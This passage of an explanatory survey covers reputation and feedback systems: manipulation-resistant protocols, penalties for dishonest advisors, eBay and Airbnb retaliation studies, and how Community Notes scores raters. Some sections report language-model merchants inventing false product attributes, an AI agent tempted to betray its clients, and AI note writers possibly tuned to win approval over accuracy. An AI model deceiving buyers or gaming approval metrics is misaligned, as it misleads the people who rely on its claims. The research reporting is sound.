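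Prost's system scores each account by the lowest of several signals, so an attacker has to fake all of them. In his simulations, networks of fake accounts lost rank once they used the attack more than lightly, but the ranks of honest accounts matched their quality less closely.

### Christiano's protocol

The influence limiter suits a buyer who hears from the same advisors many times. But in a large community, two users may rarely have dealt with the same seller, and a buyer may never deal with a seller twice. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a protocol designed for this case. In each period, one user accepts or rejects a chance to deal with a resource, such as a seller or a restaurant. Accepting brings a payoff between −1 and 1.

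An earlier version, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), describes a protocol with these steps:

1. Every honest user runs a copy of the same algorithm on the same public record. The algorithm gives a probability of accepting each offer, which starts at 1.
2. A public source of random numbers turns the probability into a decision, so that everyone can check whether the user followed the protocol.
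3. A user who accepts announces the payoff to everyone.
4. The algorithm divides the payoff by the probability of acceptance, as in the rules for consulting one advisor at a time, and updates its probabilities for future offers.

The algorithm adjusts the probabilities so that no group of users would have done much better by dealing only with resources of its own choosing. It does this without classifying anyone as honest or dishonest. There are far too many possible groups to check one by one, so it keeps a table of pairs and solves a single large optimisation problem. No probability ever falls to zero. This wastes some interactions on bad sellers, but a false warning can't permanently prevent buyers from discovering that a seller is good.

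The guarantee is that every group of honest users, at once, gets a total payoff nearly as high as if its members had known from the start which resources were worth dealing with. People who love horror films and people who hate them can therefore share one system, and neither group's taste has to be the correct one. The 2016 protocol works even when most users are malicious, and the number of interactions each user needs doesn't grow with the size of the community. It also allows the quality of resources to change over time.

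In the 2014 version, "nearly" means that a group's total shortfall is at most a constant times the cube root of N × T², where N is the number of users, T is the total number of interactions, and payoffs are between −1 and 1. Ignoring the constant, if all the users are honest and have 1,000 interactions each, the shortfall is up to 0.1 per interaction. Reducing it to 1/30 per interaction would take 27,000 interactions each. Christiano suspected that a better method could reach 1/30 with 900, and proved that no method could make the total shortfall grow more slowly than the square root of N × T.

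This formula protects a small honest group much less. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 users are honest, and everyone has 1,000 interactions. The total shortfall could be 100,000, or 1,000 for each honest user, which is the most any of them could have earned. Malicious users can also increase T by inventing interactions among themselves. The published version states a stronger result, that adding malicious users does very little damage.

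The protocol in the 2014 version assumes that all users see the same announcements and can verify who made them, and that interactions happen one at a time, with each result available before the next decision. If k interactions happen at once, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to k. The bounds were also too loose to discourage an attacker from creating many fake accounts. Christiano suggested that new users could pay a deposit before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction went well.

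The most important assumption for advice is that honest users report their payoffs truthfully, which the protocol gives them no reason to do. In one version, where users deal with one another instead of with sellers, they make payments to even out their gains, so a user can pay less by understating its gain. Christiano used Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on two-party bargaining to argue that no protocol with the same guarantees can be incentive compatible in general.

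### When a lie is worth more than the influence

Both guarantees limit the harm to buyers but not the liar's gain. Resnick and Sami argued that attackers will have no incentive to attack if the damage is limited. That is reasonable if attackers' profit is roughly proportional to the damage they do, but a single false recommendation may be worth thousands to a seller while adding less than 1 to the buyer's loss.

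Suppose b3 has a reputation of 1 and the prediction for s4, a poor seller, is 0.1. b3 reports 0.9, and b2 believes it completely. When s4 fails to deliver, b3's reputation drops to 0.20. At the rate of growth in the earlier example, b3 can regain full influence with about 14 more reports. b3 does better by lying if s4 pays it more than those reports and the lost influence are worth to b3.

An advisor with a longer record can lie without losing any influence, because influence stops at 1 but reputation can keep rising. The reputation above 1 is much like the surplus of trust units that Kerr and Cohen noticed. With a reputation of 3, b3 could tell this lie twice and still have a reputation of 1.4. About five honest reports of the kind in the example would restore the reputation lost to each lie. The bound on net damage still holds, because b3's honest reports improved b2's predictions.

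The bound also does not depend on the value of each sale, so b3 can still give good advice on cheap purchases and harmful advice on expensive ones. An operator could scale the changes in reputation by the value of the sale. Advisors on small sales would then take even longer to earn any influence.

The limiter measures only how a report changes the current prediction. In a recommender system that learns from past ratings, an attacker can submit ratings that distort later predictions, and Resnick and Sami left this problem open. They also left open how to correct for users not choosing at random which items to try and rate.

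A good reputation can increase the temptation to lie. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an AI agent that can either keep working honestly or take everything clients have currently entrusted to it. Clients entrust more to an agent with a better reputation, so it gains more from a single betrayal. For an advisor, the equivalent is the total value of the purchases that depend on its advice. A deposit could deter b3 from lying if b3 stood to lose more than it would gain, but the operator usually doesn't know how much s4 has offered.

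## Punishing dishonest advice

A system that punishes dishonest advisors by cutting their influence can take away only the influence they have. Newcomers have almost none, and advisors about to leave the market no longer need any. The system can still punish them by taking something else they value, such as a deposit or the right to trade.

The operator has to decide what triggers the penalty, how large it is and how long it lasts. False flags limit its size. Suppose the operator fines b3 each time its test flags one of b3's reports, but keeps b3 on the list of advisors. A lie raises the chance of a flag from q, the false-flag rate, to p, the catch rate, so the fine deters any lie worth less than (p − q) × fine. An honest advisor pays q × fine per report on average and will stop advising if that exceeds v, the value of its place on the list each round, so the fine can't exceed v/q. The table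 compares the fine with permanently dropping a flagged advisor, which deters lies only up to a limit set by p, q and the value of future rounds. It assumes that v = 1 and p = 0.5.

| False-flag rate q | Largest lie that exclusion deters | Largest fine honest advisors will accept | Largest lie that fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 10 | 4 |

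A fine can deter larger lies than exclusion can, but at the maximum fine an honest advisor gains nothing from advising, so the operator would have to set the fine well below that maximum. The operator also has to be able to collect the fine, and an advisor that can abandon its account will never pay more than its deposit.

Increasing the penalty with each offence eases the problem of false flags. If the test flags honest advisors rarely and liars often, a short first penalty does honest advisors little harm, and later, longer penalties fall mostly on liars.

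### Punishing both sides of a disagreement

Papaioannou and Stamoulis, in *A Mechanism that Provides Incentives for Truthful Feedback in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, designed a penalty of this kind for networks whose members exchange files and other services directly. Each member is sometimes a client and sometimes a provider. A client who rates a provider is advising everyone who might use that provider later, but nobody else saw the transaction, so the system can't check the rating. It asks the provider for a report too:

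1. After each transaction, both parties report whether it succeeded and give a measurable figure, such as the number of bytes transferred.
2. If the reports match, the system adds the rating to the provider's reputation. It also lowers both parties' non-credibility scores by d, a number between 0 and 1, though never below 0.
3. If the reports differ, or only one arrives, the system bars each party from trading for b^score periods, where b is greater than 1 and the score is that party's own score before the disagreement. It then raises both scores by 1.

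Under mutual punishment, the system punishes both parties to a disagreement, because at least one is probably lying and it can't tell which. It ignores any ratings that a barred member gives or receives, and anyone caught trading with a barred member gets the same penalty as for a new disagreement. Newcomers start with a fairly high score, so a liar gains little by re-entering under a new name.

In one of Papaioannou and Stamoulis's cases, b is 2.77, d is 0.5 and newcomers start at 1.46. Suppose b3, who is honest, first trades with b5, who always reports the opposite of what happened. After that, b5 trades only with honest members, while b3 trades three times with honest members and then with another liar.

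| Trade | b3's partner | b3's ban (periods) | b3's new score | b5's ban (periods) | b5's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b5 | 4.4 | 2.46 | 4.4 | 2.46 |
| 2 | Honest | None | 1.96 | 12.3 | 3.46 |
| 3 | Honest | None | 1.46 | 34.0 | 4.46 |
| 4 | Honest | None | 0.96 | 94.1 | 5.46 |
| 5 | Another liar | 2.7 | 1.96 | 260.6 | 6.46 |

b3 and b5 get the same ban for their first disagreement. After that, b3's score falls with each honest partner, while b5's keeps rising. b5's first four bans add up to 145 periods, and the average member stays for only 150. b3 loses about 7 periods in all. Each of b5's lies also gets an honest partner banned.

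The rule works less well against members who lie occasionally. A member with a score of 0 that lies once is banned for one period, and two matching reports bring its score back to 0. It could therefore lie in every third report and lose one period each time. In the simulations, members looked for a service in about half of all periods, so each lie would make the member miss about half a purchase on average. Gaur and colleagues' φ(1 − r) penalty has the same weakness, since it is also lightest for members with the best records.

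### How many liars the system can withstand

Mutual punishment depends on honest members being the majority of those still trading. If 55 of 100 members are honest and nobody is barred, an honest client meets a liar 45% of the time, and a liar meets an honest member 56% of the time. Liars therefore get slightly more bans. With fewer liars in the market, honest members disagree less often, their scores fall and the gap widens. With 45% liars and well-chosen settings, honest members were free to trade about 95.5% of the time and liars about 4.5%. At those rates, fewer than 4% of the members free to trade at any moment are liars.

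Papaioannou and Stamoulis simulated a network of 1,500 members, with new ones constantly replacing those who left. Nine in ten were poor providers, whose services succeeded 10% of the time. The other members' services succeeded 90% of the time. Clients chose the provider with the best reputation. The liars colluded and always rated each other well.

| What the liars did | Largest share the system withstood |
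|---|---|
| Reported the opposite of what happened | 45% |
| Claimed that they always succeeded and that outsiders always failed | 40% |
| Switched at random between these two strategies | 33% |
| Claimed the same as in the second row, and served only each other | 12% |

When 45% of members were liars, honest members received at most 10% fewer successful services than they would have in a network without liars, not counting the first 250 periods, when nobody had a record yet. The 33% figure used a lower standard, requiring only that honest members do at least as well as liars. Liars who didn't collude also disagreed with each other, and the system could withstand them even when they made up 55% of members.

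Liars who serve only each other are the hardest to deal with because they disagree with honest members less often. A dispute can arise only when one of these liars is the client of an honest provider. The first ban has to last about 26 periods to keep them out long enough, and it also applies to the honest provider.

When honest members disagreed about 2% of transactions because the outcome was a matter of taste, they lost about 10% of their successful services. At 5%, they lost about 20%. The system therefore suits factual questions, such as how many bytes arrived, much better than matters of taste, such as whether a meal was good.

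The settings also have to fit the network. Papaioannou and Stamoulis chose them with a mathematical model, aiming to bar honest members no more than once in their lifetime and liars every time they traded. Errors of 10% in the estimated length of membership or rate of requests made little difference. Much larger changes to b and the starting score cut honest members' trading time by up to 20% and made the bans on liars far less effective. To be fairer to honest members, they also tried making a ban more likely for whichever party had the worse record, but this version didn't work when a large share of members were liars.

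In a further experiment, members learned by adjusting how often they lied from one lifetime to the next, according to which change had left them free to trade for longer. They all became honest when 45% lied at first, but all became liars when 55% did. Universal honesty and universal lying are both equilibria here, much as in peer prediction. The members cared only about avoiding bans and gained nothing from a successful lie, so the experiment doesn't show that bans can outweigh a bribe from s4.

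### Going along with a lie

Mutual punishment rewards agreement, even when both reports are false. Suppose b2 receives a bad service and expects the provider to claim it was good. If b2 tells the truth, the system will bar it and raise its score by 1. If b2 also says the service was good, it avoids the ban and its score falls by 0.5. When neither party can see the other's report, telling the truth is the safer choice only if b2 thinks the provider is more likely than not to admit its failure. The simulated members couldn't make this choice because honest ones always told the truth.

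In *CONFESS: Eliciting Honest Feedback without Independent Verification Authorities*, Jurca and Faltings have the seller report first. The buyer and the seller each pay a fee in advance. If the seller admits cheating, the system records a negative report and returns both fees. If the seller says it delivered, the buyer reports next. If she agrees, the system records a positive report and returns the fees. If she says the seller cheated, the system believes her and records a negative report, but it keeps both fees, so she loses money by complaining.

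Jurca and Faltings also proved that no system can guarantee honest reports about a seller who deals with each buyer only once, if buyer and seller both care only about money and know this about each other. The seller could cheat one buyer, treat everyone else well, and pay the cheated buyer a small amount to report that all was well. The other buyers' experiences are no evidence of how she was treated, and she has no future dealings with the seller to protect. The result also holds for any fixed number of dealings that both sides know in advance, since a buyer with no reason to be honest in the last one has none in the earlier ones either. Peer prediction avoids this problem by assuming that a seller treats all its buyers alike.

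The result allows for repeat buyers. In Jurca and Faltings's example, a hotel charges $140 a night and a guest returns each year with probability 0.7. The fee is $20 for the hotel and $1 for the guest. If the hotel cheats her and she says nothing, it gains $7. If it denies cheating and she complains, it ends up $45 worse off, including the $20 fee, than if it had treated her well. In a single stay, cheating therefore pays only if the chance of a complaint is below 13%. Without the fee, the limit would be 22%.

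A guest who thinks only about tonight will confirm the hotel's lie to save $1, but one who expects to return may pay the $1 to build a reputation for complaining, like the pizza service's customer. The nearest trustworthy hotel costs $14 more, so good treatment here next year is worth $9.80 to her after allowing for the chance that she won't return.

This works only if the hotel is unsure whether she cares only about money. If it is certain that she does, the formula allows up to 8.6% of the recorded reports to be false. If it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she always tells the truth, it will cheat her at most once, and fewer than 0.3% of the reports will be false.

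The guest's fee can be tiny because it only has to outweigh what she might gain from a false complaint. In *CONFESS: An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism for the Online Hotel Booking Industry*, Jurca and Faltings gave the example of a guest who complains falsely so that the hotel will have more free rooms next time. They also noted that the guarantees no longer hold if a hotel fails by accident or a guest misjudges her room, and that a guest who has once confirmed a lie can never again build a credible reputation for honesty. A hotel could also invent guests to bury its negative reports, so they suggested charging for new identities or for each transaction.

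### Forgiving small differences

Penalties for even small disagreements fall heavily on honest people. One remedy is a tolerance band, a range of differences that the system doesn't punish. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) used one in *Perceptions and Truth* to get useful information from agents reporting on their own quality, who know themselves best but also want high scores. They proved that no mechanism can make every score exactly match the truth if agents care about their own scores as well as the accuracy of everyone else's. An agent that overstates its own quality raises its score without making anyone else's less accurate.

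Their punish-reward rule compares the agent's self-report with the average of what others say about it. If the two are close enough, the agent's score is halfway between them. Otherwise, the system subtracts the whole gap from the others' average. Suppose the others' average is 0.60 and the band is 0.10 either way:

| Self-report | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 |
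| 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |

An agent that knew the others' average would report exactly 0.70, but in practice it can only estimate that average. Suppose its true quality is 0.60 and the others' average has a standard error of 0.05, so the band extends two standard errors on each side. The agent's best self-report is then about 0.627, a small exaggeration that is unlikely to be penalized. This exaggeration brings its expected score to about 0.600, which matches its true quality. An honest self-report would give it an expected score of 0.595, because an honest report sometimes falls outside the band by chance.

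Yang and colleagues used a tolerance band in a penalty called CARP, which they designed for the merchants run by language models that invented product attributes. CARP penalises sellers for false claims about their own goods. It doesn't judge advisors, but an operator that penalises advisors faces the same question about the shape of the penalty. After each round of sales, a seller loses this much reputation:

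P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, complaints − τ)

Here r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, "complaints" is the share of its customers who complained, and c sets the overall strength. The band, τ (tau), is about 0.075. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake. As long as most sellers are nearly honest, the operator can estimate how often this happens from the sellers with the fewest complaints. It then sets τ somewhat above that rate.

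The slope, λ (lambda), is about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none for the same rate of complaints. The φ(1 − r) penalty, by contrast, shrinks as reputation rises. Yang and colleagues argued that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each false claim leads to fewer complaints, and a larger penalty per complaint makes up for the missing ones. They assumed this pattern instead of measuring it, and left estimating it from audits to future work.

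The table compares CARP with a flat penalty of c × complaints. The losses are in multiples of c.

| Complaint rate | Flat penalty | CARP, reputation 0.2 | CARP, reputation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

Yang and colleagues tested the penalties in simulated markets of 30 merchants over five rounds, with four language models and 30 versions of the market. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under CARP, 96% under the Beta rule and 91% under a strong flat penalty. They kept only 89% under CARP without its band. With all four models, CARP gave the best balance between protecting buyers and sparing honest sellers.

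A perfectly calculating merchant could stay inside the band while inventing enough to mislead 2.3% of buyers. That figure could reach 8.8% if customers complained less reliably, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The language models were much worse at this. When they were told about the band and instructed to stay just inside it, 47 to 77% of the attributes they added were false, and their reputations collapsed.

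The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants invented. They saw their reputation and sales every round but didn't connect a fall with their own false claims. A short note after each fall did work. It told the merchant that a change in its last listing was hurting it and that it should reverse the change. With a version that kept reminding the merchant after its reputation recovered, the invented share of added attributes dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of the same length, sent at the same times, had almost no effect.

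Yang and colleagues concluded that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. The note never mentions honesty, and merchants whose reputation never fell didn't receive it and kept inventing attributes. But the note does state what caused the loss and what to do about it, so some of the change may come from following an instruction. An operator can send such notes only to agents whose prompts it controls. A marketplace that hosts other people's agents can impose the penalty but can't make sure the agents learn from it.

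For advisors, the band is probably the more useful part. An operator could penalise an advisor only when its rate of disagreements was clearly above the normal rate, so most differences of taste would go unpunished. The operator would also need to guard against bad-mouthing, because a rival who could file enough false complaints could push an honest seller out of the band. In the CARP simulations, honest sellers received mistaken complaints but no malicious ones.

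### Retaliatory ratings

Under mutual punishment, a seller can hurt a critic by denying the complaint. On a site where buyers and sellers rate each other, the seller can also retaliate with a negative rating. Until 2007, eBay published each rating as soon as someone submitted it, so the second party could see the first party's rating before responding.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers rated 87.4% of buyers who had already rated them and 51.4% of those who hadn't.

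The correlation between the two ratings also depended on their order. It was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Sellers gave negative ratings sooner if the buyer had already given one. The median delay was 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days if the buyer's rating was positive.

The table covers the transactions in which both sides left a rating. Bolton and colleagues counted negative, neutral and later withdrawn ratings as problematic.

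| Buyer's rating | Seller's rating | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 451,227 |
| Positive | Problematic | 357 |
| Problematic | Positive | 3,239 |
| Problematic | Problematic | 4,924 |

Buyers who gave a positive rating received a problematic one less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 60% for buyers who gave a problematic rating. Some of these deals will have annoyed both sides, and both parties could agree to withdraw their ratings, which adds to the last row. But when both ratings were problematic, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. When the buyer complained and the seller's rating was positive, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first.

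A seller's retaliatory rating hurt the buyer because about half of all traders had completed at least five deals as a buyer and five as a seller, and eBay combined both kinds of rating in one score. A buyer who complained could therefore lose sales as a seller. Retaliation also gave sellers leverage, since a buyer who had just received a bad rating was more likely to agree to withdraw both ratings.

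Many buyers seem to have stayed silent as a result. Bolton and colleagues cited an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. Yet 67% of members with any ratings had a perfect record, and 80.5% had more than 99% positive ratings.

Such silence makes good and bad sellers look nearly alike. Suppose one seller disappoints 21% of its buyers and another disappoints 5%. If satisfied and dissatisfied buyers were equally likely to leave ratings, the sellers' ratings would be 79% and 95% positive. If nine in ten of the dissatisfied buyers who would otherwise complain stay silent, the figures become 97.4% and 99.5%, even though every rating is honest.

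### Hiding ratings until both are in

eBay wanted to stop retaliation without losing the benefits of reciprocity, since the prospect of a good rating in return encourages people to leave one. Bolton and colleagues compared two changes. A blind system would publish the two ratings only when both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. The alternative kept the existing ratings and let buyers add detailed ratings of the seller, which the seller couldn't trace or answer.

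The freelance site RentACoder had already moved to a blind system in 2005. The average correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 over the previous 15 months to 0.21 over the next 21 months. Average ratings hardly changed, and coders received fewer ratings. On eBay's Brazilian site, which also used blind ratings, 18.7% of ratings from buyers were problematic, compared with 1.4% in the United States. That comparison is weak evidence, because Brazilian buyers may have had worse experiences for unrelated reasons, such as the postal service.

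Bolton and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory experiment with 192 students over 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller chose its quality, from 0 to 100%, after the sale. Buyers paid automatically and had no way to cheat, so any bad rating from a seller had to be retaliation. Each student traded under one of three systems:

| | Immediate ratings | Blind ratings | Immediate ratings plus detailed seller ratings |
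|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Gain in market efficiency | – | 16% | 27% |

Efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved, was 47% with immediate ratings. Only detailed ratings raised efficiency by a statistically significant amount. Under both new systems, buyers gave harsher ratings to items of middling quality. The high correlation in the last column shows that reciprocity continued in the ordinary ratings, but buyers could give their honest opinion in the detailed ones. The ordinary score may still mislead a new buyer who looks at nothing else.

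eBay introduced the detailed ratings in spring 2007. In May 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings at all. Bolton and colleagues regarded ratings by buyers alone as the surest way to end retaliation, but noted that some buyers also misbehave. They also pointed out that many people build up a reputation as buyers before they start selling, and ratings by buyers alone would take that route away.

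Airbnb couldn't easily do the same, because hosts have good reason to want to know how a guest treated other people's homes. Until 2014, Airbnb published reviews immediately, as eBay had done. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, tested a change in a large experiment on the site that began on May 8, 2014 and covered stays that ended by June 12. The control group's reviews appeared immediately. In the treatment group, neither side could see the other's review until both had submitted theirs or, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, two weeks had passed since checkout.

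The change reduced both retaliation and the exchange of favours, and ratings fell. Guests and hosts also wrote more reviews, and sooner, whereas blind ratings had reduced participation in the laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues attributed much of the increase to curiosity, since writing a review was the quickest way to see what the other person had written.

In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin wrote that the researchers had detected no effect of the better reviews on market outcomes, even with large samples. The laboratory experiment may have found a larger benefit because its sellers could change their quality at will and had little besides ratings to restrain them. Airbnb's hosts may also have had good reasons to treat guests well whether or not reviews were blind.

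Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, either. In another experiment, Airbnb offered guests an incentive to write reviews. The extra reviews were more negative than the usual ones but less closely related to listing quality, and guests ended up with worse matches.

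## How Community Notes rates its raters

X, formerly Twitter, tracks how its raters' judgements turn out and uses that record to decide whose ratings count. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. By June 2025, 1.15 million raters had given 133 million ratings to 1.87 million notes. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can test the system. It often revises the rules. The formulas for scoring raters date from its September 2024 documentation, and the rules for judging notes date from March 2025.

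### How a note gets its status

X launched the program in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and at first it favoured the notes with the most helpful ratings, whoever had given them. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cite research showing that contributors tended to rate their political allies' notes as helpful and their opponents' as unhelpful. X then switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It fits every rating to one formula:

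predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The algorithm infers each viewpoint, a positive or negative number, from who has agreed with whom, without any data on the raters' politics. It chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. A note gets Helpful status and appears under the post on X if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

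The table shows two invented notes. The average is 0.17, the value the algorithm finds in X's own data. The raters' leniency is 0, and their viewpoints are 0.8 and −0.8.

| | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Predicted rating, one side | Predicted rating, other side | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Second note | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.01 | No |

If four out of five raters came from the first side, the second note would have the higher average rating, 0.76 to 0.67. The algorithm would still reject it, because it attributes the first side's high ratings to a shared viewpoint.

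When a note qualifies for Helpful status, X holds it back for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose that status. Notes can get Not Helpful status in several ways. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) added a rule for notes that both sides dislike, which applies if at least three raters from each side have rated the note, neither side's average rating is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is at most 0.3.

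Most notes receive neither Helpful nor Not Helpful status and stay in Needs More Ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 8.9% of human-written notes received Helpful status and 4.1% received Not Helpful status.

### Two scores for each rater

Rating Impact is a running total that determines who may write notes. New contributors start at 0 and can write once they reach 5, according to Twitter's 2022 announcement. A contributor's total rises when they rate a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status the note later gets. It falls when the rating is the opposite of that status. X applied the rule to new contributors first and then to everyone. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the company's explanation that the rule had raised the average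 quality of notes.

The Rater Helpfulness Score is a ratio that decides whose ratings count. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines it as

score = (s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings the contributor has made and s is the number that matched the note's final status. The last term, h, is the number of notes the contributor rated helpful that other raters strongly identified as harassing or abusive.

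A rating is valid only if the note eventually becomes Helpful or Not Helpful. The contributor must also have rated the note within 48 hours of its creation and before it first got a status. If a note later switches between Helpful and Not Helpful, all ratings made before the latest switch become valid.

Suppose b3 rates 100 notes. Eighty never get a status, and b3 rates five of the others too late. That leaves 15 valid ratings, of which 11 match the note's status and 4 don't, so b3's Rater Helpfulness Score is 11/15, or 0.73. If each match adds one point to Rating Impact and each mismatch subtracts one, b3's total is 7. The table compares b3 with three other contributors, each of whom has rated more than ten notes, none of them abusive.

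| Contributor | Matches | Mismatches | Rating Impact | Can write notes? | Helpfulness score | Passes the 0.66 cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b3 | 11 | 4 | 7 | Yes | 0.73 | Yes |
| b3 with two more mismatches instead of matches | 9 | 6 | 3 | No | 0.60 | No |
| Careful newcomer | 4 | 0 | 4 | No | 1.00 | Yes |
| Busy but unreliable | 28 | 22 | 6 | Yes | 0.56 | No |

The busy contributor can write notes because Rating Impact grows with the number of ratings, even though X ignores many of their ratings. A rater needs about two matches to make up for one ordinary mismatch, but far more after rating a harassing note as helpful. If b3 had done this, b3's score would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.07, and b3 would have needed 27 matches in a row to get back to 0.66.

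### How X drops low-scoring raters

X runs the formula twice in its main model. The first run gives each note a provisional status, which X uses to score the raters. It then drops some raters and runs the formula again on the remaining ratings. To stay in, a rater needs at least ten ratings in total, at least one valid rating and a score of at least 0.66.

Raters who also write notes must pass two more tests. The average helpfulness of their notes must be at least 0.05, and the share of their notes that became Helpful, minus five times the share that became Not Helpful, must be at least 0. Someone with R Street Institute's average figures for human writers (8.9% Helpful and 4.1% Not Helpful) would fail the second test, since 8.9 − 5 × 4.1 is −11.6. X says the second test removes only a small percentage of raters.

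The main model counts ratings only from people who score at least 0.66, and those who score 0.95 get no extra influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticise the model for giving all raters equal influence on its estimate of a note's quality, which they say slows consensus and leaves the estimate open to noisy or strategic raters. They propose estimating each rater's sensitivity to quality and including it in the formula.

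X also runs separate models for particular topics, and these skip the filter because it would remove too many ratings. A rater who fails the test can therefore still affect some notes.

### AI note writers

AI programs have also written notes since September 2025. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes X's principle that these programs, like people, must earn the ability to write notes through their contributions. Human raters and the usual algorithm judge their notes, and a program can lose the ability to write if raters don't find its notes helpful.

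But AI writers don't earn their standing as people do, by first rating other people's notes well. X's programming interface lets developers find posts that need notes and propose notes for them, but X doesn't mention a way to submit ratings in its description of the interface. X also enrols AI writers separately and, according to R Street Institute, hasn't published the criteria.

By March 2026, 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 notes. Of these, 18.0% had become Helpful, about twice the human rate, and 2.3% had become Not Helpful. Among notes that got a status, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were Helpful. AI writers would also easily pass the test for authors, since 18.0 − 5 × 2.3 is 6.5. The comparison with human notes isn't quite fair, because AI writers can only propose notes on posts they consider misleading, while about 18% of human notes argue that a post isn't misleading.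 Raters who rejected an AI note most often said that the post didn't need one.

These figures measure raters' approval. The R Street Institute suggested that the AI writers may be optimised, by design or otherwise, for what the algorithm rewards, including neutral wording and good sources. These usually go with accuracy, but a program trained to win approval could learn to use them in inaccurate notes.

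### Does the system reward honesty?

Both scores reward raters for matching the final status, and so for predicting what other people will conclude. Suppose b3 thinks a note is helpful, but believes that if it gets any status, there is only a 30% chance that the status will be Helpful. An honest rating would then lower b3's Rating Impact by 0.4 points on average, and a dishonest one would raise it by 0.4. Like Ottaviani and Sørensen's advisors, b3 does best to report the verdict it expects. If b3 dislikes lying, it can skip the note without losing points, but the note then gets one fewer honest rating.

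Two rules prevent b3 from copying the verdict, though b3 can still guess it. Ratings made after a note's first status don't count, so b3 can't go through old notes and agree with the result. Ratings made after 48 hours don't count either, because X publishes all rating data at that point and b3 could look up how a note was doing.

In R Street Institute's data, 71% of the notes that got a status were Helpful. Someone who rated every note as helpful without reading it could therefore expect a score of about 0.71, if their valid ratings were typical, and would pass the 0.66 cutoff. They could also expect to unlock writing after about a dozen valid ratings. The main obstacle is the penalty for approving abusive notes, because this rater would need more than 200 valid ratings to make up for one penalty. Such a rater does limited harm, since the formula would treat the constant approval as leniency.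 But they could pass without using the good judgement that the score is supposed to identify.

Honest raters can lose standing for several reasons:

- Strict raters reject many notes that most people find helpful. The formula corrects for their strictness when it estimates how helpful a note is, but the Rater Helpfulness Score compares their uncorrected ratings with the final status.
- An expert who spots an error that both sides have missed gets a mismatch for being right.
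- When enough dishonest raters coordinate, they decide what the final status is, and the filter then removes honest raters.

Community Notes penalises honest partisans less than one might expect. If only one side likes a note, its status usually stays at Needs More Ratings, and no rater gains or loses standing. Honest partisans lose standing only when they disagree with a verdict that others on their own side helped to reach.

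### Manipulation

The same rule protects people who try to suppress notes. If b3 and its allies rate a good note as unhelpful and the note never gets a status, their ratings never become valid, so a successful attack doesn't affect their records. False warnings have the same advantage under TRAVOS.

Attackers who wait until a note is Helpful risk even less. Their ratings come too late to be valid, but X states that invalid ratings affect a note's status as much as valid ones do. If the attack pushes the note back into Needs More Ratings, the attackers lose nothing. If it pushes the note to Not Helpful, their ratings count as matches, and the honest raters who approved the note get mismatches.

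People have used Telegram channels to ask for particular ratings on notes. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, described one case in the Columbia Journalism Review, in which a note became Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate it as not helpful, and about a day later it lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but the Tow Center found at least 20 other cases of similar requests on this channel or another. The average note has only about 71 ratings, so a few dozen subscribers enrolled as raters could make a large difference.

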